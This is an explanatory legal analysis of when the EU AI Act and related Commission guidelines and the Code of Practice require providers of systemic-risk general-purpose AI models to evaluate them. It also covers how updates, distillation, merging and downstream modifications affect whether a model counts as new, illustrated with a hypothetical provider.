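# When the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

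## The legal texts and what they say about timing

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks on which many different products can run. Companies that put such models on the EU market must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires companies with the most capable models to evaluate them and manage the risks they pose, but it does not specify when the evaluation has to happen. The timing comes from other documents, whose legal force varies widely.

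### Models, providers and the AI Office

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which the Act counts training computation) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that exceeds this threshold but can only transcribe speech does not qualify.

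A general-purpose model *with systemic risk* has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this threshold to change as capabilities grow. In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and a provider that disagrees must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. That impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety,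 security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A hypothetical provider finalises a training plan of 6×10²⁵ FLOP on 2 February 2026. The plan is six times the threshold, so the presumption will apply to the model. The provider starts its large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities, on 2 March and releases the model in the EU on 1 September. On 1 December it ships an update trained with a further 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning.

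The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. A company based outside the EU, for example in California or Hangzhou, is a provider if it supplies its model in the EU. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This can happen through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot on a website. A company that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is still the provider. An open-source licence exempts some providers from parts of the documentation duties, but a provider whose model carries systemic risk must still comply with Article 55.

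The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through the AI Office, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. The Commission's guidelines describe a collaborative and staged approach, in which the AI Office encourages informal contact while a model is still in training and expects providers of models with systemic risk to report without waiting for a request.

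### The wording of Article 55(1)

Point (a) of Article 55(1) requires the provider to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market ..." of the model. This assessment is a wider judgement about risk, and the results of the model testing under point (a) are one of several inputs to it.

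Points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1) contain no date, no interval, and not even the word "before". Other provisions do limit timing. Point (c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Article 52(1) gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. The omission from points (a) and (b) therefore looks deliberate, presumably to leave the schedule to instruments that the Commission can revise more easily than a regulation.

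The wording does imply something about timing. If evaluation is meant to identify and mitigate risks, a provider that first tests its model after release has missed the chance to mitigate the risks that the release itself created. The list in point (b) extends the relevant period to before and after release. Risks from development arise during training, for example if someone steals the partly trained weights, so an assessment just before release comes too late for them. Risks from use arise after release and may take forms that nobody tested for.

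The Commission in effect treats Article 55 as applying before a model is released, since it counts the large pre-training run as the start of the model's lifecycle. The word "development" in point (b) supports this view. On a strict reading, however, a company that has trained a model but not yet released it might have no obligations under Article 55. The article addresses "providers", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

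### Recitals 114 and 115

The preamble is more explicit. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, states that a provider should have to carry out the evaluations its model needs, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The testing may be internal or, as appropriate, done by independent outsiders.

The words "in particular" emphasize one moment without excluding others, and "first" limits that moment to the model's initial placing on the market. This plainly covers the hypothetical provider's release on 1 September 2026. The wording does not directly settle whether the 1 December update is covered, because if the updated model is still the same model, its first placing on the market has already happened.

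Under Recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for instance through risk-management policies, monitoring after release and appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The word "continuously" applies to assessing and mitigating risks, not to evaluating the model. This matters in practice because a serious round of testing takes time and specialist staff, and no provider can run one every day. A provider can keep its view of the risks up to date from incident reports and new research, and test again when the old results no longer support that view. The recital does not specify how out of date results may become before that point.

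*Recital 115*, on the same European Commission site, repeats that providers should assess and mitigate possible systemic risks but does not say when. It covers serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model, so the legislature did contemplate harm from a model that nobody outside the company had yet used. It also calls for adequate cybersecurity, if appropriate, throughout the model's lifecycle, but that phrase concerns protecting the model and its infrastructure and is weak grounds for inferring a testing schedule.

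### How much weight each text carries

The Act's articles are binding, while its recitals explain why the legislature adopted the articles and help courts interpret them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has long held that a preamble has no binding force of its own, so the Commission could not fine a provider for breaching recital 114. It could, however, fine a provider for breaching Article 55(1) and cite recital 114 to show that an evaluation first carried out after release falls short of the article. That argument is strong for testing before release, which both the recital and the stated purpose of evaluation support, but weak for any particular interval after release, because neither the recital nor the article mentions one.

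The guidelines have even less legal weight but matter more in daily practice. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission states in them that it will base its enforcement on this interpretation, while judging each case on its facts. A provider that departs from the guidelines therefore risks the Court disagreeing with it. The Commission's position is that providers must carry out assessment and mitigation under Article 55(1) continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. They may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The Commission does not specify how long the intervals should be or which decisions count as key. Release is an obvious candidate, and giving a company's own staff access to the model or shipping a large update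 are plausible ones.

Most of the concrete scheduling is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which is voluntary. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says that signatories accept "binding obligations" under one of the Code's commitments, but then describes the Code as only a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, regard as adequate. The second description is safer. Signing is a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and a signatory that misses one of the Code's dates loses that demonstration to the extent of the failure. Whether it has also broken the law depends on Article 55. Signing also does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025)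 notes. Harmonised standards, the technical norms meant to replace the Code eventually, would create one.

For companies that sign the Code, the European Commission has committed to focus its enforcement on whether they follow it, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by "other adequate means" that it meets them. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The guidelines suggest doing this with a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. Throughout the model's lifecycle, such a provider may also receive more requests for information and for access so that the AI Office can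 run its own evaluations. Non-signatories may choose a different evaluation schedule, but they should expect to justify it against the Code's timetable.

### When the duties and powers began, and what changed in 2026

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, though it said that they applied in full before then. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

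The invented provider planned its model and trained it for five months before 2 August 2026, when the duty to evaluate already applied but nobody could penalise a breach. It released the model on 1 September 2026, thirty days after the enforcement powers began. Breaches in the early months could still have had consequences, because the European Commission announced that from 2 August it would enforce, with fines, against providers not fully compliant on that date. A company that had skipped evaluation during training and had nothing to show for those months would have been exposed to fines. The position of one that skipped early tests and caught up in July is less clear.

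The EU amended the Act less than a week before the enforcement powers began. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, as Lewis Silkin noted in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes for companies to prioritise, and none of them changes the evaluation of models. The closest gives the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

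The European Parliament and Council replaced a single paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), which deals with codes of practice. They did not change Article 55 or the provisions that set the dates of 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2027. The old paragraph let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. The Commission no longer has that power, so section 5.1 of the guidelines is out of date on this point. It now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking the Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result. The legislature's reason for the change was that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. As a result of the change, the Commission can no longer use an implementing act under Article 56(6) to make the Code's schedule general law.

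The guidelines and the Code can change without new legislation. The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or a court ruling makes it necessary, and may amend or withdraw them. Its web page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives one publication date, 18 July 2025, and mentions no revision. Article 56(8) makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging review and adaptation of the Code, particularly as standards emerge. The Omnibus did not change the Code's text. A provider planning a release should still check the Commission's site for the current version of both.

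The duty to evaluate comes from Article 55(1) in every row of the table below. The right-hand column gives the text that sets the timing.

| Moment | What the provider should do | Text behind the timing |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Assess risks from the start of the large pre-training run; run quicker evaluations at points fixed in advance | European Commission guidelines, section 2.2; the Code |
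| Before first placing on the EU market | Perform the necessary evaluations, including adversarial testing | Recital 114; the Code |
| Before wider internal use | Evaluate at any access level fixed in advance as a trigger | The Code; the guidelines, if the step is a "key decision" |
| Before a significant update | Check whether earlier results still hold, and evaluate again if they do not | The Code; the guidelines, if the step is a "key decision" |
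| After release | Monitor continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals | Recital 114; the guidelines, section 2.2; the Code |

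## How the Commission tells a new model from a version

The invented provider's December update uses a further 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. If the update is a new model, its release on 1 December is also a first placing on the market, so recital 114 applies to it directly. If it is another version of the old model, any duty to evaluate it before release must have another basis.

The Act does not define "version" or specify when a changed model becomes a different one. Under the Commission's guidelines, that depends on who makes the change. A provider's own updates are versions of the same model, whatever their size, but someone else who makes the same change can become the provider of a new model.

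### The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run

Developers build a large model in stages. After some small experiments, they pre-train it on a very large body of text and other data, which gives it its general capabilities. In post-training, they fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They may also derive other forms of the model through quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision; merging, which combines the weights of several networks; and distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher".

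In section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission explains that techniques like these make it hard to tell one model from the next, so it interprets "model" broadly. Its starting point is the large pre-training run, which it describes as the foundational run on a large amount of data. Any later development downstream of that run, by the provider or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

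The invented provider's model begins its lifecycle on 2 March 2026. The half-trained copy saved in May, the September release and the December update are all the same model. That would still be true if the provider hired a contractor to do the reinforcement learning. A bigger update would not change it either, because section 2.2 does not limit how much compute the provider may add or how much the model's capabilities may change.

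The distinction between a new model and a version also determines whether the provider needs new documentation. The provider draws up technical documentation once for each model and keeps it current throughout the model's lifecycle, so in December it revises the existing file instead of opening a new one. Its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk under Article 55(1) also applies to the model and continues without a break from March.

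Citations of this passage by paragraph number are unreliable. In the text that the European Commission approved on 18 July 2025, C(2025) 5045 final, section 2.2 is printed as paragraphs 22 to 24, with the lifecycle rule in paragraph 23. But the Commission's own cross-references don't match the printed numbers. They put the compute criterion for outsiders in paragraph 60, which is printed as 63, and the definition of training compute in paragraph 115, which is printed as 118. The mismatch seems to be clerical, because three passages that continue a list or an earlier paragraph have their own numbers. One of them comes before section 2.2, and without it the lifecycle rule would be in paragraph 22. Citations of paragraphs 22 and 23 may therefore refer to the same sentence, so the section number is a safer reference.

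### What the Commission dropped from the April 2025 draft

The rule was narrower in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which was open for comment from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The consultation separated "distinct models" from "model versions", terms that section 2.2 of the final guidelines does not use. The lifecycle already began with the large pre-training run, but a company could produce a distinct model either by conducting another large pre-training run or by modifying an existing model with enough compute.

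The AI Office presumed a significant change once a modification used more than a fixed amount of compute. For the duties on systemic risk, that amount was a third of the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP. For the duties on all general-purpose models, it was a third of 10²² FLOP, or roughly 3×10²¹ FLOP. The AI Office was then proposing 10²² FLOP as the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

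The December update used about seven and a half times the April draft's limit for systemic risk, which was a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under that draft, it would have been a distinct model with its own first placing on the market, and the provider would have had to assess its risks separately. A much smaller update would also have counted as a distinct model, because the limit was less than 6% of the 6×10²⁵ FLOP in the training plan. The limit for the general duties was lower still, at about 1/18,000 of the planned compute, so almost any serious round of fine-tuning on a model of this size would have needed its own technical documentation.

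The final guidelines omit the draft's compute test for a provider's own changes and its statement that another large pre-training run makes a distinct model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, also reports that modifications by the same entity could create a new model under the draft, whereas the final text keeps the original provider's later development within the model's lifecycle. The Commission also dropped a remark that a different version "may warrant a new systemic risk assessment" and that the Code would specify when. It replaced this remark with the continuous duty, and the Code does contain rules on reassessment after a material change.

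The Commission gave no specific reason for dropping the test, and on versions it said only that models are hard to delineate. The AI Office had warned that this part of the draft, particularly the focus on pre-training, was "especially likely to change". The Commission did explain in a footnote why it raised the general-purpose threshold from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. Some of the small models behind the old figure were non-commercial research models.

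On these numbers, the largest developers would have crossed a fixed compute limit with nearly every update. That would have multiplied documentation without helping the AI Office identify which updates mattered, which may be why the Commission dropped the compute test. It would not explain why the Commission also dropped the sentence about a second pre-training run, which was easy to apply and would have settled one of the harder cases below.

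### Outsiders and the one-third criterion

A company that modifies somebody else's model is a "downstream modifier". Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for the modified model, though recital 97 acknowledges that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". The European Commission decided that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to check, the Commission added an indicative criterion, under which a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

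In the April draft the limit for outsiders was a third of the Act's or the guidelines' own thresholds, the same fixed amounts that applied to a provider's own changes. The Commission changed it to a ratio and gave the reason. For a standard language model, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. Fine-tuning on a given amount of text therefore costs ten times as much on a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would catch that fine-tuning on the large model and miss it on the small one. Dividing the compute of the modification by the compute of the original cancels P, and what remains is roughly the new training data as a share of the old.

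Suppose the invented provider publishes its weights in September, and an unrelated company downloads them and runs the same training that the provider runs for its December update. The update uses 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, about 42% of the original 6×10²⁵. This exceeds the one-third threshold, so the company becomes the provider of a new model. Because the original carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. If the original provider makes the same change, the result is a new version of a model it already has a duty to assess.

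| Who trains the update of 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider, or a contractor acting for it | Distinct model, because the update exceeds about 3×10²⁴ FLOP | Same model; no compute test applies |
| An outsider that knows the original compute | Outsider becomes a provider, because the update exceeds about 3×10²⁴ FLOP | Outsider becomes a provider, because 42% is more than a third |
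| An outsider that cannot know or estimate the original compute | Same result; the original compute is irrelevant | Outsider becomes a provider, because the update exceeds a third of 10²⁵ FLOP |

The bottom row shows the fallback for a modifier that does not know the original model's training compute, which few developers publish, and cannot estimate it. The modifier then uses a third of the Act's threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk. For this model, that is a sixth of the ordinary threshold, so an outsider planning a mid-sized modification has good reason to find out or estimate how much compute went into the original.

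The 42% figure is also uncertain, because the European Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If the original model used 7.8×10²⁵ FLOP, 30% more than reported, the same update would be 32%, just under a third. The percentage also depends on which version an outsider starts from. By December the provider has spent 8.5×10²⁵ FLOP on what the Commission regards as one model. An outsider that starts from the December weights and adds 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP has arguably used only 29% of the original compute, so it could make as large a change as before and stay below the criterion. The Commission also does not explain how to treat an outsider that makes several modifications in a row, each under a third.

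An outsider can also escape duties that would fall on the original provider for the same change, the reverse of what happens with the December update. Take a model trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and so not presumed to carry systemic risk. If its provider adds 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, the total reaches 1.05×10²⁵ and the presumption applies. If an outsider adds the same amount, it has used only 31% of the original compute and does not become a provider under the criterion. In April, the AI Office had covered this case with a separate rule, under which an outsider that knew the original compute figure would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk once the total passed 10²⁵. The Commission left that rule out of the final section on modifiers.

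The Commission can still act in such a case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts this less carefully, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small modifier could easily mistake that for a safe harbour, which the guidelines do not provide.

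Compute can also be a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers at the firm DLA Piper report having seen institutions quickly and materially change the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them with modest data sets and far less than a third of the original compute. The lawyers give no measurements, so their observation shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

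It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many customers fine-tune a model through the provider's programming interface. The customer supplies the data, and the provider's computers train the model and store the resulting weights. The Commission would judge these arrangements case by case, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. Under that approach, if the weights never leave the provider's servers, the fine-tuned result could well be a version of the provider's own model.

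### What the Code means by "model"

According to the Code's glossary, "model" can mean either a single version or all the versions relevant to systemic risk taken together, depending on the context.

The double meaning fits the two tasks providers have under the Code, which are judging whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable and testing the model. To judge the risk, a provider has to consider every form of the model that could cause harm, which might include the released version, a variant with different tools, and a form without safeguards that only the company's staff can use. Each test, however, covers one set of weights with particular tools and safeguards. The invented provider has the same model in September and December, but its September results describe the September version. The fact that both versions belong to one model does not establish that those results also hold for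 the December version.

Readers of the Code have to work out each time which meaning of "model" applies. A provider might be tempted to choose the convenient one, for example by testing a single version and reporting the result as a finding about the model. The temptation would be greater under the guidelines alone, because section 2.2 has no separate term for a version.

### Hard cases

Section 2.2 works well for a company that pre-trains once and then improves the result. It is less clear when the new network has more than one ancestor or has undergone something like pre-training twice. The annex to the guidelines helps a little. It explains which computation providers must count when they compare a model with the compute thresholds, to determine whether the model is big enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk. Although these counting rules were not designed to determine whether two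 networks are the same model, they show how the Commission thinks about ancestry.

Distillation is the most important case because companies can use it to make a cheap model that performs nearly as well as an expensive one. Suppose the invented provider spends 5×10²⁴ FLOP training a small student, with its 6×10²⁵ FLOP model as the teacher. If the student is a version of the teacher, Article 55 covers it from its first day. If it is a separate model, the presumption does not apply because the student's own compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider would still have to comply if the student in fact had high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated it.

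In the annex, the European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the parent, or teacher, model in distillation. This exemption doesn't settle whether the student is a new model or a version of its teacher. Leaving out the teacher's training compute suggests that the student is a separate model, but the exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently thinks that teacher and student are sometimes one model and sometimes two. Providers must, however, count the compute a teacher uses to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they later discard. If the invented provider had its teacher generate a huge private data set for the student, that work alone could push the student's total over 10²⁵.

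The wording of section 2.2 supports treating the student as a version of the teacher when it starts from the teacher's weights, even if the provider has removed some of them. It supports treating the student as a separate model when it starts from random weights and goes through its own large pre-training run. A student that starts from random weights but learns only from the teacher's outputs falls between these cases. A cautious provider would treat it as a version, because the Commission lists distillation among the techniques through which a provider may develop "a 'model'", in the singular, and everything the student learns comes from the teacher's pre-training. A provider that treated it as a separate model could argue that the student inherits no weights from the teacher's run.

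A merged model is easier to classify when all its weights come from one pre-training run. If a provider averages the weights of two fine-tuned forms of its September model, the result is another version, because the merging is further development downstream of the same pre-training. Combining weights from two separate pre-training runs produces a network downstream of both, and section 2.2 does not settle whether that network is a version of one of the old models or a new model. Under the annex, providers must count the compute behind all the weights they combine, so merging two networks trained with 6×10²⁴ FLOP each gives a model of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold although neither original did. That result is hard to reconcile with treating the merged network as merely a version of one of the originals.

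An outsider can merge two published models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation and so falls far short of the one-third criterion for either original. Yet the counting rule gives the merged model the combined compute of both. If the merged model is more capable than the originals, the Commission would have to rely on the underlying test of significant change.

The clearest case of a new model is one pre-trained again from random weights. Its weights do not derive from the old run, even if the provider reuses the code, the data and what its engineers learned. The annex supports this view, because it does not require providers to count compute that helped a model only through lessons learnt by humans.

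Suppose that in 2027 the invented provider starts the second run from the weights of the December version, training on a vast new body of text with a further 2×10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice all the compute it has used so far. Under the April draft, another large pre-training run made a distinct model. Under the final text, the run is development downstream of the March 2026 run, so the result is the same model. But the run also looks like a foundational run on a large amount of data, which would begin a new lifecycle. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes the lifecycle as beginning with the "first" large pre-training run, and on that reading the 2027 run would not begin a new one. That reading is natural, but Freshfields added the word "first"; the Commission writes only of "the" large pre-training run.

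The annex does not settle whether the 2027 network is a new model. Providers must count the compute used to produce any existing weights from which they initialise a model, so the total here is 2.85×10²⁶ FLOP whether the network is the old model or a new one. Section 2.2 is probably better read as treating it as the same model, because the Commission's language about later development makes no exception for the provider's own work, though most engineers would call the network a new model.

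The result is similarly awkward when reinforcement learning uses more compute than pre-training, though here the law is clearer. If the December update had used 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.5×10²⁵, it would have exceeded the compute planned for all of the original training and still been a version. The definition of the large pre-training run allows for later "post-training enhancements" and sets no limit on them. Yet providers must count all compute that directly updates the parameters, including reinforcement learning. Under the rule on private synthetic data, they should probably also count the compute the model uses to generate attempts for scoring, but they may leave out the training of the auxiliary models that do the scoring. The Commission thus accepts that reinforcement learning builds capability as pre-training does, but lets only pre-training start a lifecycle.

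That choice rested on the AI Office's view in spring 2025 that pre-training still accounted for the vast majority of the compute behind the most advanced models. If a company comes to spend most of its compute after pre-training, the start of the large run is still a sensible date for the duty to begin, but it becomes a less and less reliable way to tell whether two releases several years apart are meaningfully the same model.

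A product's name does not affect whether it is a new model or a version. The Act mentions a provider's "own name or trademark" to identify who the provider is, and section 2.2 does not refer to what the provider calls the result. The invented provider's December update would still be a version if it were sold under a new name with a higher number, while a network pre-trained again from random weights would be a new model even if it kept the old name. If a service offered under one name passes each question to one of several separately pre-trained networks, the provider has several models.

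### A test based on behaviour

The Commission could have based the distinction on how much a model has changed, regardless of who changed it. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), working for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explored this approach in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They argue that whether a model counts as new should not depend on whether a provider modified it before releasing it again or it went on learning in use. They also concede that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

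Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators give the original and the altered model a score in each of four cognitive domains, and add up the absolute differences:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|,

where o and a are the scores of the original and the altered model. If a model scored 3, 3, 2 and 4 in September and 4, 3, 3 and 4 in December, the distance would be 2. If an update in March then raised the first score to 5, the distance from September would be 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up in this way. A provider could not avoid making a new model by splitting one large change into many small updates, provided that regulators always compared with the original.

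They also describe a finer method, which compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement reflects how much probability both models give to the same answer options. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same average accuracy would show by chance. A value of 1 means the models always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

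Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. But this focus on breadth is a drawback when assessing systemic risk, because a model's four broad scores would hardly change if it became much better at one dangerous chemistry task and nothing else. The question-by-question comparison could detect such a change if it included questions from the right field, but someone would first have to suspect a change in that field.

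Either method is also a poor trigger for evaluation, because the provider would have to test the updated model to find out whether it was a new model that had to be tested. The researchers suggest using proxies that take less work to measure, such as the amount of compute or data in the modification, once studies have established how well these predict changes in behaviour. That moves back towards a compute threshold, but one based on measurements. The researchers set no numerical limit for any of their methods and leave that choice to policymakers.

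### Arguments for and against the broad notion

The best argument for treating all of a provider's later work on a model as part of that model is that it prevents the provider from avoiding its duties by relabelling. Otherwise, a provider might describe a powerful half-finished network as a separate research model that it never placed on the market, and that therefore falls outside the Act. It might do the same with a form that lacks safeguards and that only its staff use. The Commission treats both as stages or versions of the model that the provider releases later, so the provider must assess their risks too. A provider could also try to leave behind a record of incidents by retiring a model and presenting an updated copy as a new one. Under the Commission's broad notion of a model, those incidents remain part of the same model's record.

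Relabelling would be less useful for avoiding the compute threshold, since the counting rules already require providers to include the compute behind weights they reuse. Section 2.2 is useful because it keeps the duty continuous after a model qualifies and because it is simple to apply. A provider always knows which pre-training run its product came from, but it might argue for months about whether an update was significant.

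Critics can point out that Recital 97 of the Act acknowledges that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new models, without limiting this to companies other than the original provider. The AI Office quoted the recital in April to support a test for a provider's own changes. The Commission chose to apply the recital only to outsiders, and the Court of Justice might disagree with that choice. The Commission can reply that the recital uses the word "may" and does not specify when a modification creates a new model.

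The Act has a rule for changes to high-risk AI systems but no equivalent for models. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" of a system, broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under recital 128, a system changed in this way should count as new and undergo a new assessment. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Brussels research centre CERRE therefore urges operators to anticipate which modifications will trigger new obligations. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that the rule could not simply be copied across to models because a general-purpose model has no intended purpose to depart from.

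A modification that uses 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP produces a version if the original provider makes it, but a new model if another company does. This difference is less unfair than it may seem, because the original provider already has to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, including those from its own updates. An outside company has no such duty until it becomes a provider, and the Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large an outside modification will change the risk. Without the one-third criterion, nobody would have to assess the modified model.

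The later deadline of 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 creates a more serious difficulty. If every later development belongs to the same model, a company that released a model in June 2025 could ship much stronger versions throughout 2026 and claim the later deadline for all of them. Under the April draft, an update using more than roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP would have been a distinct model, with duties from its release. The Commission could answer that it judges each case on its facts. The broad notion of a model prevents some kinds of evasion but leaves room for this one until the deadline passes.

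The most important objection for the timing of evaluation concerns the word "first" in recital 114. The invented provider first places its model on the market on 1 September 2026, and no later release of that model counts as a first placing, however much the provider changes it in December or in the three years after. A broader definition of a model therefore leaves fewer releases covered by the recital's clearest words.

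The European Commission can respond that the duty under Article 55(1) is continuous and that its guidelines call for more thorough measures before key decisions, which plausibly include shipping a large update. This response is convincing for a company that follows the Code, because the Code requires it to reassess a model after material changes. A company that has not signed the Code can point out that the Commission never lists updates among the key decisions and that the guidelines do not bind providers. It would still have to explain how results from September identify the risks of a model that it has since trained with 42% more compute.

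## When the duty starts, and evaluation during training

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. But Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model may become one weeks into training or years after release. Until then, Article 55 does not require the provider to evaluate it.

### When a model acquires the status

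The European Commission holds that the duties apply as soon as a model meets either condition in Article 51(1), high-impact capabilities or designation. A model with high-impact capabilities has systemic-risk status without any official decision. If the status comes from a Commission decision that the model is equivalent to one with such capabilities, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

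In most cases the date depends on compute. The presumption in Article 51(2) refers to computation "used" for training. Read literally, it arises when the running total passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be well after the provider draws up its plan. Suppose the invented provider spreads its 6×10²⁵ FLOP evenly from 2 March to 1 August 2026. It uses about 3.9×10²³ FLOP a day and passes the threshold around 27 March. For the first 25 days of the run, the model's lifecycle has begun, but the model is not yet presumed to carry systemic risk. A provider gains little from this delay, because it must notify the Commission before the run starts and, if it follows the Code, finish its Framework before those 25 days end.

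A model can also have high-impact capabilities below the compute threshold. If a provider trained a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and it matched the most advanced models, it would immediately count as a model with systemic risk. But under the European Commission's interpretation, only the compute thresholds currently require a provider to notify the Commission, so this provider might never report the model. The provider might not even know that the model qualifies, because it would have to evaluate the model to find out.

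### Notification before training begins

The two-week limit for notification under Article 52(1) can start before training, as soon as "it becomes known" that the model will meet the threshold. Companies plan large training runs and allocate computing resources to them in advance, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before training starts. A provider may have to notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold.

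The invented provider fixes its plan on 2 February 2026 and must notify by 16 February, two weeks before the run begins. It reports its compute estimate to two significant figures, 6.0×10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify yet, but should monitor its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle in case the total rises.

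When notifying the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Before training, the model cannot be tested, so the Commission accepts forecast benchmark results, such as those from scaling analyses, which extend a trend measured on smaller models to the planned size. It does not accept the argument that safeguards will remove the risk, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk that the provider has to assess.

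The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers these arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider that delayed its evaluations in the hope of an exemption would lack evaluations for part of the time the duties applied.

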